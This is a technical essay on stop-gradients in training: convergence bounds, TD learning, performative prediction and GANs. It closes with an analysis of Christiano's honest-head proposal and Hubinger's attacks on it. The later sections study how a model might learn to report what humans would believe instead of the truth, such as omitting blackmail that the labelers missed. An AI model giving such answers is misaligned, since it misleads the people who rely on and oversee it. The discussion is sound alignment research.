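Suppose J depends on some parameters θ and on a quantity φ that responds to them, so that φ = φ*(θ). The full derivative has two terms:

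dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)·(dφ*/dθ)

A stop-gradient on φ drops the second. If φ*(θ) minimises J for the current θ, then ∂J/∂φ is zero and so is the dropped term. Economists call this result the envelope theorem. For example, let

J = ½(φ − θ)² + ½(φ − 4)²

The best φ is halfway between θ and 4. At θ = 0, the best φ is 2, and the derivative of J with respect to θ, with φ held fixed, is θ − φ = −2. Substituting the best φ into J gives ¼(θ − 4)², whose derivative at θ = 0 is also −2.

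The theorem requires φ to minimise the same loss. If φ minimised only the first term, it would equal θ, and J would become ½(θ − 4)², with a derivative of −4 at θ = 0. But the blocked derivative θ − φ would be zero for every θ, so training would never change θ.

The stop-gradient that Jia and colleagues put on their softmax weights narrowly misses this condition. Their weights wₜ do not maximise the combined score p̂ = Σₜ wₜpₜ. They maximise p̂ + αH, where H is the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If the loss used p̂ + αH, detaching the weights would change nothing. With p̂ alone, the dropped term is

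wₜ(pₜ − p̂)/α

Jia and colleagues point out that this term reinforces itself. When the final answer is wrong, the term raises the scores of steps that already look suspicious and lowers the others, so an early wrong guess about which step is faulty can become entrenched.

If φ is only close to optimal, the dropped term is at most |∂J/∂φ| times |dφ*/dθ|. A program can therefore check the condition by backpropagating J to φ and measuring the size of the gradient there.

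### When the error is smaller than the gradient

Suppose the error is at most a fraction q of the full gradient:

|g − ∇J| ≤ q|∇J|, with q < 1

Then g·∇J is at least (1 − q)|∇J|², which is positive, so a small enough step against g lowers J. If ∇J changes by at most S per unit of distance, any step size up to 1/S gives

J(θ − ηg) ≤ J(θ) − ½η(1 − q²)|∇J|²

CAGrad's guarantee uses the same argument, with c in place of q. At q = 0.5, three quarters of the guaranteed decrease remains. The condition also prevents updates from stopping where ∇J is nonzero. If g is zero, the error is as long as ∇J, which q < 1 allows only if ∇J is also zero.

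The two-output example from the previous section shows how the condition can hold early in training and fail later. Take k = 1 and start from a = b = 0. The outputs agree there, so the dropped term k(a − b) is zero and the two gradients are identical. With very small steps, the blocked update then follows the curve b = ½a² to its end point at (1, ½):

| a | Error relative to the full gradient | J |
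|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.69 | 1.76 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

J falls until a is about 0.69 and then rises. It keeps falling for a while after the relative error passes 1, because a relative error below 1 is sufficient but not necessary for J to fall. The relative error grows because the full gradient shrinks as training approaches the minimum of J, but the dropped term does not. If we had compared them only early in training, we would have accepted this stop-gradient.

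### How far from the minimum training can stop

A bound on the final error needs an assumption about the shape of J. J is strongly convex with constant m > 0 if, for any two settings θ and θ′,

J(θ′) ≥ J(θ) + ∇J(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + ½m|θ′ − θ|²

Let θ̂ be a fixed point of the blocked update and θ* the minimum of J, and suppose the error at θ̂ is at most e. Since g is zero at θ̂, the full gradient there has length at most e. Two bounds follow:

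|θ̂ − θ*| ≤ e/m

J(θ̂) − J(θ*) ≤ e²/(2m)

For the first bound, strong convexity implies that ∇J(θ̂)·(θ̂ − θ*) is at least m|θ̂ − θ*|². This product is also at most e|θ̂ − θ*|, and dividing by |θ̂ − θ*| gives the bound. The second bound follows from setting θ = θ̂ in the definition of strong convexity and minimizing the right side over θ′. The minimum is J(θ̂) − |∇J(θ̂)|²/(2m), and J cannot be lower than that anywhere.

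The error is small when the coupling is weak. If J = J₀ + kC and the stop-gradient is only inside C, the dropped term is k times the slope of C along the blocked path. If that slope is never more than B, e is at most kB, so the distance bound shrinks in proportion to k and the bound on the excess in J shrinks in proportion to k².

In the two-output example, e is k/(1 + k) and m is 1:

| k | Distance from the minimum | Bound | Excess in J | Bound | Final J / best J |
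|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.0038 | 0.0041 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.125 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1.91 |

The last column is (1 + 2k)/(1 + k), so the blocked update never ends with more than twice the best possible J. That limit is specific to this example. When k is small, the bounds are close to the true values and the stop-gradient is accurate, but the coupling may be too weak to be useful. At k = 0.1, for example, output b settles at 0.09 and hardly follows a.

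### Letting the inner part keep up

The envelope theorem assumes that φ has already reached its best value for the current θ. In practice φ often has parameters of its own, which take time to adjust. Suppose each step on φ removes a fraction ηᵩμ of its distance from φ*, where ηᵩ is its step size and μ measures how strongly its loss curves. Suppose also that each step on θ moves φ* by at most s. The lag then settles at no more than

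s/(ηᵩμ)

Since s is proportional to the step size for θ, training the inner part φ ten times as fast cuts this bound to a tenth.

If θ and φ both descend J, their relative speed changes the path they take but not the minima of J. Relative speed matters more when they have different losses. Let x have the loss −x² + 2xy, and let y have the loss ½(y − 2x)², which is smallest when y equals 2x. At that value of y, the gradient for x is 2x, so descent moves x toward zero. If y updates too slowly and is still near zero, the gradient for x is about −2x, so descent moves x away from zero. With small steps, training converges only if y's step size is more than twice x's. At equal step sizes, x and y spiral outwards.

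This example meets the relative-error condition as long as y stays close to 2x. Substituting y = 2x turns x's loss into 3x², whose gradient is 6x. The blocked direction is 2x, so the relative error is two thirds.

### Temporal-difference learning

The oldest theory of a blocked update concerns temporal-difference learning, which trains v(s) toward the target r + γv(s′). The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

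One parameter is enough to make this diverge. Suppose two states have estimated values w and 2w, every reward is 0, and training uses only the transition from the first state to the second. The right answer is w = 0, but the update is

w ← w + η(2γ − 1)w

and w grows whenever γ is above ½. Raising the first estimate by 1 raises its own target by 2γ, so the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it. At γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, w grows by 8% a step and is about 2,200 times its starting value after 100 steps. The full gradient of half the squared error is (2γ − 1)²w, which always shrinks w unless γ is exactly ½. The blocked direction, (1 − 2γ)w, has the opposite sign when γ is above ½.

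Training on the other transition as well fixes the problem in this case. If the process always returns from the second state to the first, a step on the return transition multiplies w by 0.78. The two steps together multiply w by about 0.84, so repeating them shrinks w to zero.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a general version. They assume that:

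- v is a weighted sum of fixed features, none of which is a combination of the others.
- The process settles into fixed frequencies of visiting each state, and training follows the process's own trajectory.
- The step sizes shrink towards zero, slowly enough that their sum is infinite and fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

Training then converges with probability 1 to a single fixed point. Let D be the distance from that point to the true values, and D₀ the smallest distance that any weighting of the features could achieve. Both distances count each state in proportion to how often the process visits it. The theorem states that

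D ≤ D₀/(1 − γ)

and a footnote gives a sharper bound, D₀/√(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9 the two factors are 10 and about 2.3. At γ = 0.99 they are 100 and about 7.1. If the features can represent the true values exactly, D₀ is zero and training finds them.

In the proof, a round of training consists of two operations. Computing the new targets multiplies the distance between any two value functions by at most γ. Fitting the features to those targets is a projection, which never moves two functions further apart. The combination therefore brings them closer, so only one fixed point can exist. The sharper bound also uses the Pythagorean theorem. The final error, of length D, splits into two perpendicular parts, one of length D₀ and the other of length at most γD, so D² ≤ D₀² + γ²D².

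Both operations must weight states the same way. If training samples states at other frequencies, the projection can push functions apart by more than the new targets bring them together. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy observe that each step descends an error function on average, but the function changes between steps, so the method is not true steepest descent. In a shorter account, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, they report that for any sampling frequencies other than the process's own, training diverges for some process and some set of features.

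A variant called TD(λ) depends less on the blocked estimate because its targets include longer stretches of observed rewards. The factor in the first bound becomes (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 lowers this factor from 10 to 5.5. At λ = 1 the factor is 1, because the target no longer contains v. Values of λ below 1 are still common because they often speed up learning in experiments.

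This theory does not extend to neural networks. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also built a smooth non-linear function on which temporal-difference learning diverges, even when the learning follows the process's own trajectory. They call the function somewhat contrived and leave open whether temporal-difference learning can also diverge with a neural network.

### Performative prediction

A forecast that changes what it forecasts has a similar structure, as in the earlier example of meeting attendance. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the case of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it predicts a default, which makes the default more likely. The joint goal is the loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

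J(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

Here D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once the model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining on the latest data ignores the dependence of D on θ, just as a stop-gradient on the data would. It converges to a stable point, where the model is the best one for the data it produces, but this point need not minimise J.

The size of the gap depends on three constants. The loss is strongly convex in θ with constant m when the data is held fixed. A change in a data point changes the loss by at most B per unit of distance. A change in the model moves the data by at most ε times as far, where the distance between two distributions is the least average distance that the data has to travel to turn one into the other. Perdomo and colleagues then show that every stable point θ̂ and every minimum θ* of J satisfy

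|θ̂ − θ*| ≤ 2Bε/m

Their argument first holds the data fixed at what θ̂ produces. Moving the model from θ̂ to θ*, a distance D away, then raises the loss by at least ½mD². Letting the data respond to θ* can lower the loss by at most BεD. Since θ* minimizes J, the decrease must at least offset the increase, so D is at most 2Bε/m. This bound has the same form as e/m, with Bε limiting the dropped term. The extra factor of 2 arises because they assume only that the loss is convex for fixed data, and J itself may not be convex.

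One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends on a feature X, which is 1 or −1, and on the forecast. The forecast is ½ + θX and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. With squared error,

stable point: θ = μ/(1 − ε)

minimum of J: θ = μ/(1 − 2ε)

For μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, these are about 0.222 and 0.25. When X is 1, the stable forecast is 72.2%, and the event happens 72.2% of the time. The forecast that minimises J is 75%, but the event happens 72.5% of the time. This forecast has a lower J despite being less accurate, because an extreme forecast makes the outcome more predictable. A designer who wants accurate probabilities would prefer the stable point, even though its J is slightly higher.

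Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if ε is below m/β, where β limits how fast the loss's gradient changes with the model or the data. If any one of these assumptions does not hold, retraining can fail to converge. In one example, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that plain gradient steps can also diverge when ε exceeds m/β. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that the quality of the approximation also depends on how smooth and convex the loss is.

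Convergence alone is not evidence of a good result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which, once ε exceeds m/(2β), the only stable point is the maximum of J. The loss ½mθ² − βzθ has this property when the data point z always equals εθ. With m = β = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ between −1 and 1, each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ converges smoothly to zero. But J is −¼θ², which is highest, and therefore worst, at zero. Although the distance bound still holds, it is not useful at this strength of coupling, because it allows a distance of 1.5 and the best settings, θ = ±1, are only 1 away from zero.

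### Adversarial networks trained at two speeds

In a generative adversarial network, the generator's update treats the discriminator, which judges its samples, as fixed, although the discriminator will respond to the change. Suppose both networks share one loss, which the discriminator maximises and the generator minimises. If the discriminator is already optimal for the current generator, ignoring its response does not change the generator's gradient. This follows from the envelope theorem, which holds for maxima as well as minima. In practice, the discriminator is always somewhat short of optimal.

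Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, gave the networks separate learning rates and proved convergence for arbitrary losses, using a theorem that Borkar published in 1997. The assumptions are demanding:

- The gradients change smoothly with the parameters, which excludes networks built from the common ReLU unit, and the parameters stay bounded.
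- The random errors in the gradients average zero and have limited variance.
- For each fixed generator, the discriminator has a stable optimum nearby, and that optimum moves smoothly as the generator changes. The generator also has a stable end point when the discriminator stays at its optimum.
- Both learning rates shrink over time, and the generator's shrinks so much faster that its ratio to the discriminator's goes to zero.

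Training then converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can lower its own loss by a small change. When the networks learn at equal speeds, theory guarantees only that training keeps returning to a possibly very large region around the solution. The theorem gives no bound on the distance to a minimum of J, because two networks with arbitrary losses need not share a J.

Programmers also usually pick two learning rates and keep their ratio fixed, rather than letting it go to zero. Heusel and colleagues aim for a generator slow enough not to disturb the discriminator, but they warn that the disturbance doesn't depend only on the learning rate and may be small even when the generator has the higher rate. They extend the result to Adam by also assuming that the average squared gradients stay constant over time. So the theorem supports slowing the generator down, but the right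 ratio for a given pair of networks still has to be found by experiment.

### Testing a real network

To test these conditions, the designer should keep the unblocked J as a separate function in the code, even if training never uses its gradient.

1. **Compare the gradients.** At checkpoints from the start to the end of training, compute g and ∇J on the same batches. A relative error well below 1 at every checkpoint means that small plain gradient steps on the blocked update also lower J. If it is small early and above 1 late, the block is suitable for the first part of training and should come off afterwards. If it is above 1 throughout, J may still fall, but this condition no longer guarantees it, and the sign of g·∇J shows which way J is heading.
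2. **Compare the steps.** Pass both gradients through copies of the optimiser in its current state, and take the inner product of each resulting step with ∇J. If this is positive for the blocked step and close to the value for the full one, the optimiser has not made the error worse. A negative value means that the step which training really takes would raise J.
3. **Unblock at the end.** Continue training from the final checkpoint with the full gradient, and for comparison continue the blocked run for the same number of steps. If J falls clearly further without the block, the blocked update had stopped short. In the two-output example, J would fall from 1/4 to 1/6.
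4. **Vary the coupling.** Train with k, k/2 and k/4, and compare the final J each time with that of an unblocked run at the same k. If the excess falls to about a quarter with each halving, the coupling is in the range where the error is small and predictable. A slower fall is a sign of strong coupling. In the two-output example, halving k from 0.02 to 0.01 divides the excess by 3.9, but halving it from 2 to 1 divides it by only 1.6.
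5. **Vary the relative learning rates.** Train the inner part three and ten times as fast. If the result improves or training stops oscillating, the inner part was lagging. If the end point stays where it was, the stop-gradient itself has moved it, and no choice of rates will correct that. In the two-output example, training ends at (1, ½) for every ratio.

Noise adds to the measured lengths, which complicates the first test, particularly near the end of training, when ∇J is small. The inner product of the error vectors from two independent batches is a better estimate of the error's squared length. The same calculation for ∇J estimates its squared length. Dividing the first estimate by the second and taking the square root gives an estimate of the relative error. If the designer added the block to save memory, computing the full gradient for a normal batch may take more memory than is available,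 but a program can add up gradients from several small batches.

The second test is needed because Adam can turn an acceptable error into a harmful one. Suppose ∇J has one entry of 1 and twenty entries of 0.1, and the block reverses the sign of the twenty small ones. The relative error is about 0.82, so a plain gradient step still lowers J. On its first step, Adam changes every entry to 1 or −1, so the inner product with ∇J becomes 1 − 20·0.1 = −1, and J rises. Later in training, momentum can hide the difference because each new gradient contributes only a small part of the step. Running both versions for a few dozen steps from the same saved state avoids this problem.

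The third test makes sense only if J is the actual goal. Unblocking the gradient also lowers J in SimSiam, by making the outputs collapse. When output B should follow output A without moving A, unblocking lowers J by letting A move towards B.

Benchmark scores cannot replace these measurements. Jia and colleagues trained the same model with and without the stop-gradient on its weights and tested how well it found the first mistake in a solution. The blocked version did better on all four parts of the benchmark, averaging 64.31 against 62.46. Shi and colleagues also got better results on most general benchmarks when they kept the task's gradient out of a language model's first half. These results are good reasons to use the block, but they don't show that the blocked update minimises the training loss. A method can score higher on such tests because it follows a narrow training loss less closely.

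### What large networks leave unproved

The loss of a large network is not strongly convex, so there is no valid m for the distance bound. The bound on J itself holds under a weaker condition, that |∇J|² is at least 2m times the excess of J over its minimum. Some non-convex functions meet this condition, but a designer cannot verify it directly for a real network because the minimum of J is unknown. The designer can still measure the full gradient at the end of blocked training. If it is close to zero, the network is near a stationary point of J, which could be a poor local minimum or a saddle point.

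The envelope theorem doesn't need convexity, since it uses only the fact that ∂J/∂φ is zero, which is true at any smooth stationary point of the inner problem. However, a small change in θ can make the inner part jump from one solution to another, and dφ*/dθ does not exist at such a jump. The relative-error condition doesn't need convexity either, but a designer can check it only on sampled batches at a few checkpoints, not throughout training.

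Two runs can also end up in different regions of parameter space, each with its own local minimum, even if the blocked and full gradients differ by only a few per cent in the first thousand steps. Unblocking at the end then explores only the region that the blocked run has already reached. It is more informative to train with the full gradient from the start, using several random seeds and learning rates for both versions, and compare the final J on the same data. For a large model, that may take more computation than the block was meant to save, so a designer would normally do it on a smaller model and assume that the result carries over.

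## Applying the steps to a network with an honest head and a human-predicting head

In 2021 Paul Christiano proposed a design that combines an asymmetric goal, a stop-gradient and two sets of parameters that learn from different signals. A shared trunk feeds two heads, one meant to answer questions honestly and one that predicts what a human would answer. A consistency term penalizes disagreement between the heads on data where the designers trust the human answers, and the stop-gradient keeps that term from changing the honest head. Christiano presented the design as unfinished and doubted that its details would last, but it is specific enough to check step by step.

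### Two ways to answer the same question

Suppose a network receives several days of video and must answer questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. To make the training data, people watch the later footage and answer the questions. The network learns to give the same answers from the earlier footage alone.

Two different models can do well at this. Both contain a world model, an internal description from which the network works out what will happen. The honest model translates the question into the terms of the world model, finds the answer there and translates it back into words. The predictor uses the same world model to work out what the people who make the training data would say. Christiano called them the intended and the instrumental model. Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, wrote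 both as short programs, which come down to this:

```
facts     = deduce(world_model(x))
honest    = translate(q, facts)          # must encode what words mean
predictor = human_answer_to(q, facts)    # treats q as a string
```

The two models give the same answer whenever people answer correctly. If someone blackmails Alice and hides it well, the honest model reports the blackmail and the predictor does not, even though both have the blackmail in their world models.

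Christiano gave two reasons why training might produce the predictor. The predictor may be much simpler, because a good world model already describes people, and the predictor only has to use the part that describes their answers. The honest model needs a large set of rules connecting words to the world model. The predictor also fits the data better whenever the human labelers make mistakes. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* raises the same concern, especially for an AI whose task already requires it to predict people.

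An ordinary preference for simple models might solve the problem without any new method, because the honest model could reuse what the world model contains about human language. Hubinger thought this plausible but described two cases where it fails. If the world model represents people as collections of neurons, the meanings of words are hard to extract from it. If it represents human reasoning at a higher level, it includes human errors, and the simplest way to reuse it also copies them.

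The joint goal is therefore to change the part of the network that describes people until their predicted answers match the honest ones, without changing the honest answers to match the predictions. Rules for combining conflicting gradients do little for this goal, because both heads have the same correct answers on the trusted data and their losses may not conflict there at all. The damage to the honest answers appears on questions that have no training target.

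### The two-stage prior

Christiano measures a model's complexity in bits. A model has n bits of complexity if a random draw from the prior would produce it with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The prior here stands for training's built-in bias toward simple models. If several models fit the data equally well, training should favour the one with the fewest bits.

The proposal changes the prior by filling in the network's parameters in two stages:

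1. Draw both heads and a small part of the world model, without any facts about how people answer questions.
2. Draw the rest of the world model, including those facts. If the two heads disagree on the trusted data, discard this draw and repeat the second stage.

Repeating the second stage means that a model needs bits to state the condition, since it has to specify both heads, but no extra bits to make the heads agree. This saves the number of bits that corresponds to how rare agreement is.

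In Christiano's example, the world model takes a trillion bits to specify, the honest head 10,000 and the predicting head 1,000. He calculated with half of the world model in each stage. The heads agree only if the world model describes people who use language correctly. If a random description of people is no more likely to do this than a random honest head is to use language correctly, the chance is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the saving is 10,000 bits.

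| Design | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| Predictor alone | N + 1,000 |
| Honest model alone | N + 10,000 |
| Both heads, no condition | N + 11,000 |
| Both heads, conditioned on agreement | N + 11,000 − 10,000 = N + 1,000 |

One reader objected that the saving should be 9,000 bits, the difference between the two heads' bit counts. Christiano replied that the 1,000 bits measure how hard it is to look up a human's answer, which is unrelated to how often a random human would answer correctly.

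The assumption about random descriptions of people is more questionable. Christiano's own counterexample is a world model that runs physics forward from the Big Bang until creatures with language take over the world. Those creatures would use language competently far more often than a random head would, so agreement would be less surprising and save fewer bits.

The saving is also limited, because the second stage could always produce agreement by making one head a copy of the other, or by building the honest head's machinery into the world model. Christiano therefore expected this step to save at most what the honest head required, which would at best leave the honest head tied with the predictor.

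### Breaking the tie with better labels

Christiano's second step uses two ways of labelling data. In the simple one, a person answers the question. In the complex one, the designers do their best to find the true answer, using camera footage, many people's answers and help from other AI systems. They build a small dataset on which they trust the simple labels, and a larger one that adds some cases where the complex process has shown the simple label to be wrong. The heads have to agree on the small dataset, and the first head also has to answer correctly on the large one.

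Each head could now learn to be honest, to predict the simple labels or to predict the complex labels. Christiano assumed that these cost 10,000, 1,000 and 2,000 bits. A first head that predicts the simple labels fails on the large dataset, which leaves six pairs:

| First head | Second head | Cost of heads | Saved by agreement | Total above N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Simple | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
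| Honest | Complex | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Complex | Simple | at least 2,000 | at most 1,000 | at least 1,000 |
| Complex | Complex | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Complex | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

The pair he wanted takes the fewest bits to specify, unless the agreement between the complex and simple predictors is surprising enough to save a full 1,000 bits. He expected them to agree often, since the complex process usually confirms the simple label. He called the set of assumptions somewhat heroic. The complex process must be harder to predict than the simple one, and the small dataset must be rich enough to determine correct language use by itself.

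Every label also has to match the honest answer. Even a slight advantage in fit eventually outweighs any prior as the dataset grows, so repeated labelling mistakes would lead training back to the human predictor. Christiano suggested comparing pairs of answers and training only on comparisons where the better answer is beyond doubt. Some errors are harmless because the network shares them. If a person overlooks a chair hidden behind a table, and the network does not represent the chair either, the wrong label does not reward predicting people's answers over answering honestly.

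A reader of Hubinger's analysis doubted that matching the two heads' answers makes sense for open questions. An honest adviser could say many true things about how to design a chair, and choosing among them requires knowing what the asker values. Two heads that choose the same answer might therefore both have to predict a person. Christiano answered that the honest head only needs to handle closed questions, and that a debate about the best overall answer could then use that head to check facts. The reader thought this moved much of the problem from answering questions to judging debates.

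### The objective term by term

For a neural network, Christiano replaced the count of bits with distance. Let θ₀ be the starting parameters, θ₁ the result of the first stage and θ₂ the finished network. Under his prior, each stage becomes less likely with the square of the distance it moves. C(θ) is the average disagreement between the heads on the trusted data, and a large constant λ makes disagreement costly. Leaving out constants, the quantity to maximise is

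L(θ₂) − |θ₁ − θ₀|² − |θ₂ − θ₁|² − λC(θ₂) − log ∫ exp(−|θ′ − θ₁|² − λC(θ′)) dθ′

- L(θ₂) is the log-probability that the first head gives to the training answers.
- The two squared distances are the price of the first and second stages.
- λC(θ₂) penalises disagreement between the heads.
- The integral adds up the prior weight of every possible second stage θ′ that makes the heads agree. If few do, the integral is small, minus its logarithm is large, and the model recovers many bits.

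A one-parameter network shows how the integral term cancels the second-stage penalty. Let θ₀ = 0, and suppose that the heads agree and the answers are right only at θ₂ = 2. A single-stage prior gives a penalty of 2² = 4. Two stages without the integral give θ₁² + (2 − θ₁)², which has its minimum of 2 at θ₁ = 1. In the limit of large λ, the integral term cancels (2 − θ₁)² exactly. This leaves θ₁², which has its minimum of zero at θ₁ = 0.

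The same example shows a defect in using squared distances. Splitting the move into two equal stages reduced the total from 4 to 2, although it didn't make anything easier for the network to learn. With absolute distances, the total would be 2 whether or not the move was split. Christiano acknowledged in a comment that squared distances push θ₁ to cover half of every change, while his argument requires the split to be arbitrary.

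### The shortcut update

The integral is what makes the objective expensive. Let θ̄ be the average second stage when the heads have to agree but the answers have no influence. Differentiating the two terms that link the stages gives the direction in which they push θ₁:

2(θ₂ − θ̄)

The first stage should therefore learn whatever the data require that agreement alone would not supply. In the one-parameter example, agreement already leads to 2, so the direction is zero. In a real network, finding θ̄ requires nested optimisation, because a second network has to be trained until its heads agree after every change to θ₁.

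Christiano hoped to avoid the inner runs because the best second stage should change only slowly as θ₁ changes. Training could then alternate small steps on the two sets of parameters. Christiano compared this to adversarial networks, where training also assumes that the best discriminator changes slowly. Heusel and colleagues' convergence proof for such networks secures this by making the generator learn much more slowly than the discriminator. His concrete suggestion was:

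1. Update θ₂ by ordinary gradient descent.
2. Update θ₁ to minimise C(new θ₂) − C(old θ₂).

The second step has an effect only if C also depends on θ₁. This is clearest in a variant a reader proposed, where θ₁ contains the two heads and θ₂ contains everything else. Suppose a step on the data lowers the disagreement from 3 to 1 with one choice of heads, and from 0.5 to 0.4 with another. The differences are −2 and −0.1, so the update favours the first choice. With those heads, learning to answer the questions also makes the heads agree more, which is the coincidence that the two-stage prior rewards.

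This relies on a second approximation. The integral covers every possible second stage, while the shortcut covers only the steps that training takes. Christiano saw this as an advantage, because a method could compress each gradient step without having to compress the finished model, and he thought it would make the algorithm more robust. He claimed only that the update would almost optimise the objective, and he gave no derivation.

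The difference can also reward the same reduction in C repeatedly. The differences along a run add up to the final disagreement minus the initial one only if θ₁ stays fixed. If θ₂ lowers C from 3 to 1 and the next change to θ₁ raises it back to 3, the following step can receive the same −2 again. This could continue without the heads coming any closer together, so an experiment should record C itself as well as the differences.

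### Why Christiano blocks the honest head

Disagreement has more than one cure. Training could improve the description of people until they answer correctly, or it could simplify the modelled world until every question has an easy answer that anyone would get right. To remove the second incentive, Christiano treated the honest head's answer as a constant when differentiating C:

```
C = disagreement(predictor(x, q), sg(honest(x, q)))
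```

An example with two numbers shows what blocking the gradient does and what it misses. Let s be a fact about the world, which the honest head reports unchanged, and let h be human competence, so the predicted human answer is h·s. Take the loss C = ½(hs − s)² and start from s = 2 and h = 0.5. The first two columns show the result of one gradient step of size 0.1, and the last column shows the result of training on C with very small steps until the heads agree.

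| Version | s after one step | h after one step | s at agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 1.95 | 0.7 | 1.94 |
| Stop-gradient on the honest answer | 2.05 | 0.7 | 2.18 |
| Stop-gradient on both uses of s | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |

All three versions make the modelled human more competent. The full gradient also shrinks the modelled world, s, as Christiano feared. With his stop-gradient, some gradient still reaches the shared world model through the predicted human answer, and it makes s larger instead. If h were fixed, the full gradient would shrink s to zero and the blocked gradient would increase it without limit. The loss on the data directly restrains s only where there are training answers.

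Blocking the gradient along the second path as well leaves s unchanged, but the program must then specify which parameters describe the world and which describe people. In a large network, the same weights may encode both descriptions, and nobody knows how to separate them.

Christiano thought the algorithm looked much more likely to work with the stop-gradient, but he was uneasy because the stop-gradient removed his main way of reasoning about the outcome. Without it, training approximates a search for the most probable parameters under a stated prior, so we can use the bit accounting to predict which model training should find. An update with the stop-gradient may not be the gradient of any function, as the symmetry test shows for simpler cases. If it isn't, we can't use the accounting to predict which model training will find. He also worried that a search over programs has no gradients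 to stop, so he could not use that simpler setting to check the idea.

### Hubinger's attacks on the accounting

Hubinger worked on the proposal with Christiano and tested it as a contest between a defender, who proposes a prior and an honest model, and an attacker, who then looks for an unwanted model that is no more complex under that prior. Hubinger began with the version that has no stop-gradient and replaced the two answers with one answer and a yes-or-no check, which must return "yes" on all the training data. This form exposes a weakness, since the first stage can impose any condition on the second and add only the complexity of stating it.

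The bit-splitting problem is the defect from the one-parameter example. The accounting assumes that how the world model is divided between the stages does not affect its prior probability. If the real prior favors some divisions, the unwanted model can benefit too. Hubinger thought this could be fixed with an architecture in which both parameter sets can grow and each extra parameter carries the same penalty.

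The composition problem becomes more serious if the attacker moves the whole world model into the second stage and makes the check "this world model is logically consistent". That condition takes few bits to state and is hard to satisfy by chance, so it saves many bits without any honest head. The defender can respond by demanding both consistency and agreement, but the two savings may overlap. Suppose that consistency alone already determines 4,000 of the 10,000 bits of language use. Agreement then saves only another 6,000, and the honest design ends up needing 4,000 more bits than its rival. Hubinger sketched a repair with several rounds of conditioning, so that the honest head could also benefit from the consistency check, but did not work it out in full.

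If the check covers only the training data, the attacker can impose an even stronger condition by requiring the model to predict one half of each input from the other half. This may force the model to contain most of the world model, including language. Hubinger considered this attack probably the most damaging to the original proposal. The natural fix is to run the check over all possible inputs, so that the prior contains no information about the dataset.

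That repair needs a guard, because people are wrong on some inputs, and an honest head should disagree with them there. The guard requires the heads to agree only where the modelled human should be able to understand the question. The attacker can respond with a human model that understands nothing. The guard is then never satisfied, so the condition is trivially true and agreement saves nothing. Hubinger judged this essentially fatal to the repaired version, as the previous attack was to the original. A possible fix is to require agreement on basic facts about the world and to define those facts without reference to the human model.

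### Event avoidance and a sampling version of the stop-gradient

Another attack keeps both heads as intended but changes the people in the world model so that they never bring about some event that is absent from the training data. The heads then no longer have to agree about that event, and the model can leave out how people would behave in it. Hubinger's example is a person who lives for a million years. No training example contains such a person, the modelled people could be changed so that they never choose to live that long, and a description of what they would do if they did is presumably complicated. The honest head would then report accurately on a world model that wrongly rules out such events.

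This is a precise version of the simplified world that led Christiano to add the stop-gradient. Hubinger found a way to imitate the block in a search that draws programs at random, which Christiano had feared was impossible:

1. Draw the first-stage parameters from the simplicity prior.
2. Draw an old copy of the second-stage parameters, with every option equally likely.
3. Draw a new copy from the simplicity prior, subject to the agreement check. The check uses the old copy wherever the stop-gradient would be and the new copy everywhere else. If the draw fails, sample again.

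The honest answers come from the old copy, so changing the world in the new copy cannot make agreement easier by simplifying them. An event-avoiding human model therefore no longer benefits from the condition. Hubinger calculated that the intended model gains a factor of two against event avoidance, though a large enough saving from avoiding events could still outweigh that. Hubinger suspected that repeating the construction would raise the factor without limit, but had not done the analysis.

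It is uncertain whether the factor of two carries over to a network. The second step needs every function to be equally likely, but drawing weights uniformly favors simple functions, because far more weight settings implement them than complicated ones. Hubinger hoped an ordinary stop-gradient would have the same effect but said there was no strong justification for expecting it. The construction also assumes that agreement fully compensates for the honest head, so the rocks-for-brains attack still works against it.

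### A simpler statement, and the worry about identical heads

In January 2022 Adam Scherlis restated the core idea without neural networks. Let a be the first-stage choice, b the second-stage choice and G the condition that they must satisfy together. If the procedure redraws b until G holds, the probability of each pair that satisfies G changes from p(a, b) to

p(a, b) / p(G | a)

where p(G | a) is the chance that a random b satisfies the condition given a. A choice of a that few values of b can satisfy gets the largest boost. For example, let the wanted pair have probability 0.001 and the unwanted pair 0.02. If a random b satisfies the condition 1% of the time for the wanted a and 50% of the time for the unwanted one, the new probabilities are 0.1 and 0.04, and the wanted pair comes out ahead. A reader compared this to a door. A complicated lock tells you much more about the key that opened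 it than a door that yields to any push.

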